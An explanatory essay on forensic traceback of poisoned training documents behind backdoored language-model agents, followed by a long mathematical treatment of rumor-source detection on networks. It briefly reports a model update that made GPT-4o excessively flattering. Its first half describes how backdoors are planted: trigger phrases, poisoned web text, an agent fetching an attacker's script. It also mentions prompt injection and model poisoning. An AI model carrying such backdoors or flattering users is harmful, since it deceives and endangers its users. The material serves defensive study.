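# Locating the poisoned documents behind a backdoored behaviour after a model is deployed

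## What is known when a backdoor is discovered, and what has to be found

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. With a language model, the attacker plants documents in the training text, and the model learns a harmful behaviour from them. Traceback is a form of digital forensics in which investigators search, after an incident, for the training documents that caused the behaviour.

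Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer. An engineer asks it to list the large files in a folder, and it downloads and runs a script from an address nobody at the company recognises. The agent behaves normally on other folders but fetches the script again on the original one, so something in that folder's path must be triggering it. The company has the model, its training text, and a log of one input and the agent's response. It wants to know which documents taught the agent to do this. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built agents that behave much like this by planting documents in the training text.

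### How a document becomes a backdoor

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly from the public web. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model with a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as model answers to imitate and human judgements of which of two answers is better. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that different organisations often do different parts of this work. A company that deploys an agent may therefore hold only some of the data used to train it.

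Poisoned documents can enter at either stage, but web text is more exposed than post-training data, which developers usually curate in private. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show that an outsider can get content into web-scale training data through public discussion interfaces, the parts of web pages where visitors can post. Developers clean and select what they crawl, so Graf and colleagues also estimate how much of the planted content would survive, a step that earlier work had ignored.

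*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example of what a backdoored model learns. The experimenters fine-tune a small open model, which means they train it further on a narrow task, in this case answering questions such as what the capital of Peru is, correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and change the answer to agree with the user. If a user suggests Quito, the finished model answers Quito when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and Lima otherwise.

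A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, string or situation. A poisoned document is a training document that somebody planted to cause a harmful behaviour.

Triggers can be ordinary. In the incident with the folder, part of a file path is enough. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models in which a whole task, such as writing a short verse, triggers the planted content. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes a backdoor that produces hostile text whenever a certain famous person is mentioned. A disposition is a general tendency that needs no trigger, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests, so an investigator has nothing as specific as a trigger to look for in the documents.

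### The traceback problem

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) first posed the problem for neural networks. The investigator has the trained model, the training corpus, a record of the training run, and the exact input and output from one observed event, and must find the set of documents responsible for that event. Many later methods rank documents by suspicion and leave the investigator to decide where to stop.

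Later versions of the task, for language models, give the investigator less information. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) provides only the fine-tuning corpus and a user's report of one harmful code completion. The investigator does not know the attacker's method or how many files were poisoned. The investigator also lacks the gradients from training, which show how each example pushed on the model's weights, because providers of large models do not usually keep them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) sets the same task for models that follow instructions. The investigator has a prompt that brings out the backdoored behaviour and must find the poisoned samples in the fine-tuning data.

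The search is only for the documents behind the behaviour that somebody saw, even if another attacker has independently poisoned the same model. Shan and colleagues point out that the search is not very urgent, so a method that is far too slow for blocking attacks may still be good enough.

Filtering the corpus before training also tries to separate poisoned documents from clean ones, but a filter must recognise poison without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. This is hard when the poison is written in ordinary prose. A small number of poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, and Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall. An attacker can also avoid the filter altogether by breaking into the server after filtering but before training starts.

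Someone testing a finished model for unknown backdoors has only the model and perhaps a suspicion. Ordinary tests are little help. In the Peru example, the model gets about 88% of questions right when the trigger is absent, the same as without the poisoning, and nobody could find the phrase by testing without first guessing it. Hughes and colleagues made roughly 800 backdoored models to see whether a tester who knows what kind of harm to look for can recover the trigger. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct an input never recovered it, though they found other strings that made the model misbehave. Trying about 24,000 candidate strings one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the experimenters had put the real trigger among the candidates, which is much more help than a tester would normally have.

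Without an incident, it is also hard to say what counts as a backdoor. In a post that accompanies the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes the model's behaviour in a way nobody objects to. A search for every phrase that reliably changes behaviour would raise many false alarms. After an incident, the investigator at least knows which behaviour is malicious and has an input that produces it.

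### Measuring the backdoor and the search

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. In the Peru example, a working backdoor has a rate close to 100%. Published rates are not always comparable, because researchers count successes differently. Hu and colleagues give their agent 32 attempts at each prompt and count a success if any attempt produces the attacker's command, because an attacker needs only one. Sun and colleagues measure the share of responses that contain the planted content, and call an attack successful when that share reaches 60%. The rate also affects the investigation, because if the planted behaviour appears only once in a hundred attempts, the company may rerun the logged input several times, see nothing wrong and close the case.

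Precision and recall measure how well the search works. Gao and colleagues mostly work with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. If a search of such a corpus flags 24 files and 18 of them are poisoned, its precision is 18/24, or 75%, and its recall is 18/20, or 90%.

- Precision is the share of accused documents that really are poisoned: 18 out of 24, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the search finds: 18 out of 20, or 90%.

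A cruder search might find the same 18 files but also flag 800 clean ones. Its recall is still 90%, but its precision is about 2%. Gao and colleagues report a false positive rate, which is the share of clean files that the search flags. The crude search's false positive rate is 1%, which looks fairly good. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many clean files there are. With a ranked list, precision and recall both depend on how far down the investigator reads.

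False accusations are harmful because a document usually leads to somebody. If the company has kept records of where its data came from, an accused document can be traced to a data vendor, a website or a contributor, and the company may drop the vendor or go to court. If the accusation is wrong, the real source also remains in place. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker stages an incident so that the search blames an innocent provider. They want a person to confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision, and they think nobody should be blamed without reliable records of the data's origin. Gao and colleagues assume that users report incidents honestly, so they don't address the simpler attack of reporting an invented incident.

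Low recall is also a problem, because some of the people responsible may go unnoticed and the poisoned documents the search missed stay in the corpus for the next training run.

### What the investigator has access to

Only someone who has the corpus can do a full traceback, because it involves scoring or removing documents. The best-placed investigator also has checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) and enough computing power to repeat parts of the training.

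Even the model's owner may lack some of the records an investigation needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep complete activity logs, as well as a change log for each model version with the data, feedback and training methods that went into it. But in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If a backdoor is triggered under such an agreement, investigators may have no logged input to start from.

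Checkpoints are of limited use without the training documents. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) includes a test of whether saved checkpoints reveal backdoors that produce toxic answers, using four base models fine-tuned on data that was between 1% and 50% poisoned. One method of analysing the weights separated poisoned runs from clean ones moderately well, while the size of the change in the weights was a much poorer guide. A result like this can show an owner which stretch of training to examine, but not which documents within it are poisoned.

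An investigator who has only the weights has a harder task. Hughes and colleagues think this is the realistic case, since the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data after training, and an outside auditor may never have had it. The investigator can still look for the trigger, or try to make the model reproduce text it has memorised. Any such text is a lead, but there is no corpus to check it against.

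An investigator who has only a model's outputs lacks both the training corpus and the weights. Sun and colleagues present a method for cases where the investigator can query both the suspect model and the model from which it was fine-tuned. They compare the two models' next-word predictions over 141 tasks and keep the three on which the predictions differ most. They then look for phrases that recur in the suspect model's answers and never appear in the other model's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method often identified the poisoned task and the planted content, with few false alarms on clean models, but it does not identify training examples. Access to the models' internal states did not improve the search for the task, which suggests that, for this part of the problem, lacking the weights matters less than lacking the corpus.

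### Causes outside the training data

All of this assumes that a poisoned document exists. The same harmful output can have other causes, and in those cases an investigator who searches the corpus will find nothing or mistake harmless documents for poisoned ones.

Prompt injection looks the most like a backdoor. An attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it is working, such as an email or a web page. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Investigators can check the log for injected instructions, which would be in the model's input. A backdoor needs only its trigger in the input, because the rest comes from the model's weights. If the address of the attacker's script appears nowhere in what the agent read, including its standing instructions and the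 results from its tools, training becomes the more likely explanation.

The two can also occur together, since an attacker may plant a meaningless trigger string on a web page and wait for an agent to read it. It helps to give the triggered prompts to a model trained without the poison. Hu and colleagues did this, and the unpoisoned models they had trained never produced the command. A company can do the same if it still has a version of its model from before the suspect data came in.

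Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents in a database and adds them to the prompt. An attacker can poison that database instead of the training data. The method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) repeatedly retrieves the texts most relevant to the affected question and removes the suspicious ones until none remain among the top results. This problem is much smaller than tracing a backdoor to training documents, because only a few texts are added to the prompt for each question, and deleting the poisoned ones repairs the system without retraining.

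Other incidents result from the developer's own changes. In May 2025, xAI's Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The cause was in training, but there was no attacker and no planted document to find.

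A backdoor can also exist without any poisoned document in the owner's corpus. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and passes on a finished model. Such backdoors can survive when the recipient fine-tunes the model on clean data. A company that built its agent on somebody else's model could therefore search all its own files without finding the source.

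Finally, the behaviour may be an ordinary mistake rather than the result of poisoning. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. Shan and colleagues tested their tool on ordinary errors and on inputs that an attacker had altered to fool an unpoisoned model. The tool never falsely reported poisoning in these tests, but the models were image and malware classifiers, where an error is a wrong label. Ordinary errors are harder to define for an agent that writes its own commands.

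Statisticians also work backwards when they use records of who a disease or rumor has reached to estimate where it began. Can their methods help a model's owner find the documents behind a backdoor, and how do they compare with existing methods for tracing training data?

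## How the source of a rumor is estimated from who has heard it

Source detection uses observations of whom a spreading process has reached to estimate where it began. *Rumors in a Network* (Shah and Zaman, 2010) gave the first systematic mathematical treatment of the problem. *Contagion Source Detection in Epidemic and Infodemic Outbreaks* (Tan and Yu, 2023) describes the large literature that followed on diseases, computer viruses and online misinformation.

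### The spreading model and the snapshot

A network consists of nodes, such as people, and edges, which join pairs of nodes that are in contact. Nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is its number of neighbours. In the susceptible-infected (SI) model, one node starts with the rumor. A node that has the rumor keeps it and passes it to each of its neighbours after a random delay. Shah and Zaman give all edges independent delays with the same exponential distribution. Exponential delays are memoryless, which means that if a node has not told its neighbour after an hour, the remaining wait has the same distribution as the full delay had at the start.

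Later, an investigator takes one snapshot of the nodes that have the rumor (the infected nodes) and the edges between them. The snapshot does not record when each node was infected, and the investigator does not know how long the rumor has been spreading. *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (Shah and Zaman, 2011) gives the example of a computer virus that lies dormant before it disables a machine, so nobody can tell when the machine caught it.

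No node loses the rumor in this model, so the source must be one of the infected nodes. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (Zhan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the source need not be the first known case or the best-connected node. Sometimes the snapshot is not enough to identify the source. *Finding Patient Zero in Temporal Contact Networks* (Brack, Sterchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two people have been in contact, both are infected, and nothing in the snapshot indicates who was infected first.

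### Counting the possible orders

The maximum likelihood estimate is the node that would make the observed snapshot most probable if it were the source. When all the infected nodes are equally likely beforehand to be the source, no other guess is right more often. To find it, the investigator takes each infected node in turn, lists every order in which the rumor could have spread from there to the others, and adds up the probabilities of those orders. An order is possible only if every node after the first has a neighbour earlier in the order.

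This sum becomes simple on a regular tree. A tree is a connected network without loops, so only one route links any two nodes. In a regular tree, every node also has the same degree. Shah and Zaman also assume the tree is infinite, so the rumor never reaches an edge.

Suppose every node has three neighbours. The rumor can spread first to any of the source's three neighbours, and because the delays are memoryless, all three are equally likely. The neighbour that hears it is no longer a candidate for infection, but its two other neighbours now are, so there are four candidates for the next infection, then five, then six, whichever nodes the rumor has reached. Any particular order of five nodes therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6, or 1/360, wherever it starts. If every node has d neighbours instead, the number of candidates starts at d and grows by d − 2 with each infection, so all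 orders of the same length are again equally probable.

The likelihood of a source is then proportional to the number of possible orders that start from it. Shah and Zaman call this number the node's rumor centrality, R(v), and they call the node with the highest value the rumor center. On a regular tree, the rumor center is the maximum likelihood estimate of the source.

The number of orders grows very quickly with the size of the rumor, but there is no need to list them. Treat the supposed source v as the root of the tree of infected nodes. The subtree of a node u consists of u and all the infected nodes that the rumor could reach only through u. If T(u) is the number of nodes in that subtree and N is the number of infected nodes, then

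R(v) = N! / (the product of T(u) over all infected nodes u).

The factorial N! is the number of ways to arrange the nodes in a line, including impossible orders. In a possible order, each node comes before all the others in its subtree. In a random arrangement, node u comes first among the T(u) nodes of its subtree with probability 1/T(u). On a tree these probabilities multiply, which gives the formula.

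Calculating every subtree size separately for every possible source would mean N² sizes. Shah and Zaman avoid this by comparing neighbours. If the root moves from v to its neighbour u, only two subtree sizes change: u's grows from T(u) to N, and v's shrinks from N to N − T(u). So

R(u) = R(v) × T(u) / (N − T(u)),

where T(u) is the size with v as the root. A computer can add up the subtree sizes from the leaves inwards, calculate R for one node, and then work outwards with one multiplication and one division per node. The total work is proportional to N.

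### An example with five nodes

Suppose five nodes are infected. Node 1 has two infected neighbours, nodes 2 and 3. Node 2 has two more, nodes 4 and 5. Nodes 3, 4 and 5 are leaves, meaning each has only one infected neighbour. The number of orders for each source is 5!, or 120, divided by the product of the subtree sizes.

| Supposed source | Subtree sizes of nodes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Product | Possible orders | Probability on a regular tree |
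|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 8 | 8/28 |
| Node 2 | 2, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 12 | 12/28 |
| Node 3 | 4, 3, 5, 1, 1 | 60 | 2 | 2/28 |
| Node 4 | 2, 4, 1, 5, 1 | 40 | 3 | 3/28 |
| Node 5 | 2, 4, 1, 1, 5 | 40 | 3 | 3/28 |

Direct counting gives the same answers. From node 2, the other four nodes can follow in any order that puts node 1 before node 3, which is half of the 24 possible orders, or 12. From node 1, node 2 must come before both 4 and 5, which happens in a third of the 24 orders, or 8. From node 4, the rumor must go to node 2 next, and the remaining three nodes can follow in any of the three orders that put node 1 before node 3. From node 3, it must go to node 1 and then node 2, after which nodes 4 and 5 can come in either order.

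The neighbour ratio also works. With node 1 as the root, node 2's subtree has three nodes, so R(2) = 8 × 3/2 = 12. Node 3's subtree has one node, so R(3) = 8 × 1/4 = 2.

The best guess is node 2, but the probability that it is the source is only 12/28, or about 43%. The method's success rate on larger rumors depends on the shape of the network.

The ratio also gives a quick test for a rumor center. Moving to a neighbour increases the count only if that neighbour's subtree contains more than half of the infected nodes. A rumor center is therefore a node with no branch larger than half the total, and a tree has at most two. In the example, node 2 is a rumor center because its branches contain two, one and one of the five infected nodes. On a tree, the rumor center is also the node with the smallest total distance to all the infected nodes. That total is 5 for node 2 and 6 for node 1.

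### Unequal degrees

Real networks are rarely regular, and in an irregular network the possible infection orders are not equally probable. Shah and Zaman illustrate this with a star of five infected nodes. Node 1 is at the centre, and each of its four neighbours has one other neighbour, which is uninfected. Rumor centrality is 24 for node 1 and 6 for each outer node, so node 1 looks four times as likely to be the source as any one outer node.

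The true ratio is two. If the rumor starts at node 1, the central node, there are always four candidates for the next infection, so each order has probability (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. If it starts at an outer node, there are two candidates for the first step and four for each step after that, so each order has probability 1/128. Multiplying by the number of orders gives 24/256 for the central node and 6/128 for an outer one. The probability that the central node is the source is therefore one third, whereas counting orders alone would give one half.

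The mistake comes from treating every node as having the same degree. An outer node has only two neighbours and has passed the rumor to one of them. On a regular tree, passing it to only one neighbour would suggest that the node heard the rumor late and had little time to spread it. Counting orders therefore favours nodes of high degree.

Shah and Zaman correct the count by multiplying it by the probability of one representative order. They use the breadth-first order, in which the rumor reaches all the source's neighbours, then all their neighbours, and so on. For each candidate source, the investigator calculates the probability of this order from the nodes' actual degrees, then chooses the candidate with the highest product. In the star, all the orders from a given node have the same probability, so the corrected scores are exactly right. On most irregular trees the probabilities differ,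 so the chosen order may be more or less probable than the many others it represents.

In Shah and Zaman's simulations of rumors that reached 400 nodes, the correction found the exact source more often on a map of the Internet and on an artificial network with a few very well-connected hubs, but it made large errors more common on the US power grid and on a network with more even degrees. They suggest that the correction may exaggerate small differences in degree. It also requires the investigator to know how many uninfected neighbours each infected node has, whereas the plain count uses only the infected nodes and the edges between them.

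The time since the rumor began can also affect the estimate when some nodes have more neighbors than others. On a regular tree, where every node has the same number of neighbors, Yu and Tan (2024) prove in *Unraveling the Viral Spread of Misinformation* that elapsed time does not change how likely one possible source is relative to another, provided the rumor has not reached an end of the network. For example, if four nodes in a row are infected, each of the middle two is three times as likely to be the source as either end node, whether the rumor has been spreading for an hour or a week.

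Their example has three infected nodes in a row, with degrees 3, 4 and 3. The number of possible infection orders is 2 starting from the middle node and 1 starting from each end node. Weighting the orders by their probabilities still favours the middle node, with 1/10 against 1/15 for each end node. But Yu and Tan's formulas, which take the elapsed time as known, make either end node more likely than the middle one once that time exceeds about 1.4 times the average delay on an edge. The middle node has two neighbours that have not heard the rumor, which would be unlikely if it were the source and a long time had passed.

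The count can go wrong for other reasons. Zhan and colleagues note that two possible orders can have different probabilities if some edges carry the rumor faster than others, and a correction based on degrees does not account for this. The ends of a finite network also affect the estimate. On a line of nodes, the best guess is normally the middle of the infected stretch, but if the rumor has reached one end of the line, the best guess moves towards that end as time passes, because the rumor could spread no further in that direction.

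### Networks with loops

Most networks contain loops, so a rumor can reach the same node by several routes. But each node first hears it from one neighbour, so the routes the rumor actually took form a tree. Because the investigator does not know which tree, Shah and Zaman substitute a breadth-first tree for each possible source, which connects the source to every infected node by a shortest route, and apply the corrected count to that tree.

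A small example shows how a breadth-first tree leaves out possible orders of infection. Suppose four infected nodes A, B, C and D form a square, in that order, and a fifth, E, is attached to D. If the rumor began at D, it could have reached B through A or through C, and the other four nodes could have been infected in 16 different orders. A breadth-first tree includes only one of the two routes to B. If that route goes through A, the tree includes only the 12 orders in which A comes before B. If the rumor began at A, there are two equally short routes to C, and the count is 6 or 8 depending on which one the computer picks. D has the highest count either way, but if the counts were closer, this arbitrary choice could change which node is estimated to be the source.

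The rumor may also have taken a longer route that happened to be faster. A node with two infected neighbours has two chances of hearing the rumor next, so the possible orders of infection would have different probabilities even if all the degrees were equal.

Exact calculation is impractical on a general network. Luo, Tay and Leng (2014) note in *On the Universality of Jordan Centers for Estimating Infection Sources* that finding the maximum likelihood source on such a network is #P-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. Exact solutions exist for some special networks, including regular trees and certain networks with a single loop.

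### The Jordan center

*Information Source Detection in the SIR Model* (Zhu and Ying, 2012) considers a rumor or disease that nodes can lose. In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, an infected node may recover, as when somebody deletes a rumor from their blog, and cannot be infected again. The investigator can see which nodes are infected now but cannot distinguish recovered nodes from those that were never infected, so the source may be a node that looks healthy. Counting the possible orders of infection does not work here because the orders have different probabilities.

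Adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the snapshot is impractical, so Zhu and Ying look for the single most probable history and take its starting node as the estimate. They prove that, on an infinite tree, the most probable history from a given node lasts just long enough to reach the farthest infected node. Longer histories are less probable, so the most probable one overall starts at the node with the smallest distance to its farthest infected node, which is called the Jordan center of the infected nodes.

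In the five-node example, nodes 1 and 2 are both at most two steps from every infected node, so they tie. Zhu and Ying break ties by total distance, which favours node 2.

On other trees the Jordan center and the rumor center are different nodes. Suppose a hub has ten infected leaves and a chain of five infected nodes. The hub is the rumor center, because no branch contains more than half of the 16 nodes. The Jordan center is the second node along the chain, and it would be the same node if the hub had only one leaf. That node is at most three steps from every other infected node, while the hub is five steps from the end of the chain.

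For networks with loops, Zhu and Ying propose running the infection backwards. Every infected node sends out a label with its own identity, and the labels spread one step per round. The first node to receive all the labels is the estimated source.

The investigator needs the network and the list of infected nodes to find the Jordan center, but not the infection or recovery rates. Luo and colleagues prove that on infinite trees the Jordan center starts the most probable history under the SI model, the SIR model and a model with relapses, even when the rates vary from node to node, within limits. Under the SI model, if the least susceptible node has a 10% chance of catching the infection in each time step, the most susceptible can have at most about a 12% chance. This limit disappears if every node's chance is at least 38.2%. The node that starts the most probable history is not always the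 most probable source, because another node might start many histories that are each slightly less probable.

### Message passing

*Inferring the origin of an epidemic with a dynamic message-passing algorithm* (Lokhov, Mézard and colleagues, 2013) works forwards from each possible source. The method assumes that the infection began at that node and calculates, for every other node, the probability that it would be susceptible, infected or recovered at the time of the snapshot. It then multiplies the probabilities of the observed states and ranks the possible sources by the result. Nodes that the infection did not reach also count as evidence, since a good candidate should make it likely that they stayed uninfected.

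The algorithm advances one time step at a time. For each direction along each edge, it tracks the probability that the infection has not yet crossed. Multiplying these probabilities over all of a node's neighbours gives the chance that the node is still susceptible. Simpler methods let some of the infection probability flow from a node to its neighbour and back, as if the node could reinfect itself. Lokhov and colleagues prevent this by calculating what reaches a node as though that node passed nothing on. The resulting probabilities for individual nodes are exact on a tree and approximate on a network with loops.

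The method requires the network, the transmission probability for each edge and the recovery probability for each node. It doesn't require the elapsed time, because the algorithm can try several values and keep the one that best explains the snapshot. In simulations on random networks of about 1,000 nodes, Lokhov and colleagues' method usually ranked the true source higher than the Jordan center and distance-based methods did. The Jordan center did better in one range of transmission probabilities when every infected node recovered after exactly one step. In these tests, the algorithm was given the correct transmission and recovery probabilities.

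Multiplying the nodes' probabilities is an approximation even on a tree. Suppose the infection can reach node B only through node A, and that A has a 1/2 chance of infection and B a 1/4 chance. A must be infected if B is, so the probability that both are infected is 1/4, but multiplying gives 1/8. Multiplying also gives a probability of 1/8 to a snapshot in which B is infected and A is not, which is impossible under the SI model.

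Brack and colleagues compared seven methods on eight networks with recorded contact times. The three methods that multiply separate node probabilities, including message passing, were overconfident because neighbours tend to be infected together and these methods treat each infection as separate evidence. Belief propagation, a related method that considers the possible infection times of all the nodes jointly, was one of the two strongest. It too relies on known infection and recovery rates, which Luo and colleagues point out are usually unclear when a new disease appears.

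## How often the source is found, and what extra evidence adds

On a regular tree, the rumor center is the best available guess at the source. The detection probability, which is the chance that an estimator identifies the exact source, is at most about 31% for a large rumor on such a tree.

### Regular trees

Shah and Zaman calculated the detection probability in the limit of very large rumors. Dong, Zhang and Tan (2013), in *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects*, found it for rumors of any size. The table applies their formulas to a line and to a regular tree of degree 3.

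| Infected nodes | Line | Tree of degree 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 31.8% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 25.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 25.1% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

The earlier five-node example had a probability of 43%. The table's 40% is the average over all the shapes a five-node rumor can take on a tree of degree 3.

By the half-size test for a rumor center, the estimate is right if every branch of the source contains less than half of the infected nodes. On a tree of degree 3, each of the source's three branches starts with one candidate for infection and gains one more with every infection in that branch, so a branch that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. This process is known as Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one ball of each of three colours, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. Over time, each colour's share settles at a random value that depends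 mostly on the first few draws.

In the long run, a branch's share x of the infected nodes has probability density 2(1 − x), so each branch has a 1/4 chance of holding more than half of them. At most one of the three branches can hold more than half, so the chance that one does is 3 × 1/4 = 3/4. The source is the rumor center in the remaining 1/4 of cases.

For any degree d of at least 3, the same argument gives

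detection probability = 1 − d × [1 − I(1/(d − 2), (d − 1)/(d − 2))].

Here I(a, b) is the incomplete beta function evaluated at one half, which is the probability that a share drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b is below one half. At degree 3, I(1, 2) is 3/4, and the formula gives 1 − 3 × 1/4 = 1/4. At degree 4 it gives about 0.273. As the degree grows, the result approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307.

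On a line, the infected stretch always has one node at each end that could be infected next, so the longer side grows no faster than the shorter one. But the source is in the middle only if the two sides are almost exactly equal. The chance of this falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of infected nodes, like the chance of getting equal numbers of heads and tails in n coin tosses.

More infected nodes do not help to find the source. *Finding Adam in random growing trees* (Bubeck, Devroye and Lugosi, 2014) gives an argument for a related model that explains why. Somebody who has a snapshot of 100 infected nodes can simulate the next 900 infections without knowing the source, because each new node is a random choice among the current candidates. The larger snapshot therefore contains no information about the source that the smaller one lacks. An investigator does better to look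 early, and Dong and colleagues prove that on regular trees the detection probability never rises as the rumor grows.

The limits above depend on equal degrees and exponential delays, but Shah and Zaman prove that the detection probability also stays above zero on a broad class of irregular random trees with other delay distributions. The main conditions are that the source has some chance of having at least three neighbours, and that each later node has on average more than one neighbour further from the source.

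### Trees that grow more slowly

Detection is much easier on a geometric tree, where the number of nodes at distance r from the source grows like a power of r, such as r or r². On a regular tree of degree 3, that number doubles with every step. Shah and Zaman prove that on geometric trees the detection probability tends to 1 as the rumor grows, if the source has enough branches and they are similar enough. Three branches are enough if they are nearly alike.

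The difference comes from how much the branch sizes vary. On a geometric tree, the nodes that could be infected next become few compared with those already infected, and the random delays largely average out. Three similar branches each end up with about a third of the infected nodes, and none comes close to half. On a regular tree of degree 3 or more, the number of nodes that could be infected next grows as fast as the rumor, so early random differences between branches never average out. Shah and Zaman compare the infected nodes on a regular tree to witnesses whose testimony gets noisier as their number grows.

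The theorem covers only rumors that start at the centre from which the branches are measured. It also leaves out the line, where the number of nodes at each distance does not grow.

### Near misses and lists of candidates

A wrong guess is usually one of the first few nodes to receive the rumor. Shah and Zaman give a formula for the chance that the rumor center, their estimate of the source, is the k-th node to receive it. When every node has three neighbors and the rumor has spread widely, this chance is about k/2^(k+1). The estimate is the source with probability 1/4, the second node with probability 1/4, and the third with probability 3/16. It is among the first five nodes with probability 89% and the first ten with probability 99.4%, even if a million nodes have the rumor.

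For regular trees of any higher degree, the probability also falls exponentially with k. Shah and Zaman found much the same on random networks with loops. They simulated 10,000 rumors, each reaching 500 nodes, on networks of 50,000 nodes with an average degree of 10 or 20. The errors closely followed the predictions for regular trees of the same degree. An investigator who can question people could therefore start at the estimated source and work outwards.

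The investigator can also ask for a list of nodes that contains the source with a chosen probability. Bubeck and colleagues study trees that grow by uniform attachment, in which each new node joins an existing node picked at random. This growth resembles the spread of a rumor on a tree of very high degree. They prove that the length of the list depends only on the permitted chance of error, not on the size of the tree.

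One simple method ranks the nodes by the size of their largest branch and keeps those with the smallest values. With this method, a list of about 380 nodes is enough to include the first node with at least 90% probability in any sufficiently large tree. Ranking by rumor centrality needs a much shorter list when the permitted error is very small. *Optimal root recovery for uniform attachment trees and d-regular growing trees* (2024) determines how long the best list has to be. For a permitted error probability ε, its length is at most exp(c√log(1/ε)) for some constant c, which grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. Similar bounds hold for regular trees.

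Lists are longer under preferential attachment, where each new node joins an existing one with probability proportional to the existing node's degree. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the list must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed chance of error, and *Eve, Adam and the Preferential Attachment Tree* shows that roughly this rate of growth is enough. Cutting the chance of error to a tenth therefore makes the list about ten times as long.

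*Inference on the History of a Randomly Growing Tree* (2020) describes a practical way to build such a list. The investigator calculates each node's probability of being the first, given the observed tree, and adds nodes from the most probable downwards until their total probability passes the chosen level. If nodes tie, the investigator adds them all. In the earlier five-node example, the two most probable nodes have a combined probability of 20/28, or 71%. To reach 80%, the investigator must add the two nodes tied for third place, which brings the total to 93% but leaves only one node off the list. Fixed-length lists are useful only when the rumor is much larger than the list.

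### A list of suspects

Sometimes the investigator knows beforehand that only certain nodes could have started the rumor. Dong and colleagues give the example of a polluted water network, where only a few vulnerable points need checking. They assume that one of the suspects is the source and that each is equally likely to be it.

On a tree of degree 3, the probability of identifying the source of a large rumor is 75% when there are two neighbouring suspects and about 88.6% when the two are two steps apart, and it keeps rising with distance. For a connected group of k suspects, the probability is (k + 1)/(2k), which is 55% for ten suspects and never falls below 50% for larger groups.

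Even a very long list of suspects raises the chance of finding the source from 25% to about 50%. On a tree of degree 3, each neighbour who is also a suspect has a 1/4 chance of looking like a better candidate than the source. Without a list, all three neighbours are suspects. A connected group of k suspects has k − 1 edges between them, so the average suspect has 2(k − 1)/k suspect neighbours. This is always fewer than two, which keeps the average chance of success above 50%. A connected group is the hardest case for a given number of suspects, so the chance is higher when they are scattered.

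When the network is a line, a method given a list of suspects finds the source only slightly more often than picking from the list at random would. If the real source is missing from the list, the method will always pick the wrong node.

### Several outbreaks from the same source

If the same source starts several rumors and each spreads independently, the chance events that shape one rumor's spread are unlikely to recur in the next. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2015) report in *Rooting our Rumor Sources in Online Social Networks* that independent observations can greatly increase the probability of detecting the source when the network is a tree.

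The gain at degree 3 follows from the branch shares in the urn model. With two rumors of equal size, the investigator multiplies the likelihoods, and a neighbour scores higher than the source if its branch's shares in the two rumors add up to more than 1. Each neighbour has a 1/6 probability of scoring higher, and at most one can do so. The detection probability is therefore 1 − 3 × 1/6, or 50%, which is twice the probability for a single rumor. A third rumor raises it to about 65%. These gains require snapshots of separate rumors, because two snapshots of the same rumor at different times share the same chance events from early in its spread.

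### Observers who record arrival times

Arrival times help locate the source, even if only a few observers record them. Suppose two observers stand at the ends of a chain with eight edges, and the rumor takes about an hour to cross each edge. If one hears it two hours before the other, the source is about three edges from the first and five from the second. The investigator can work this out from the difference between the arrival times, without knowing when the rumor began.

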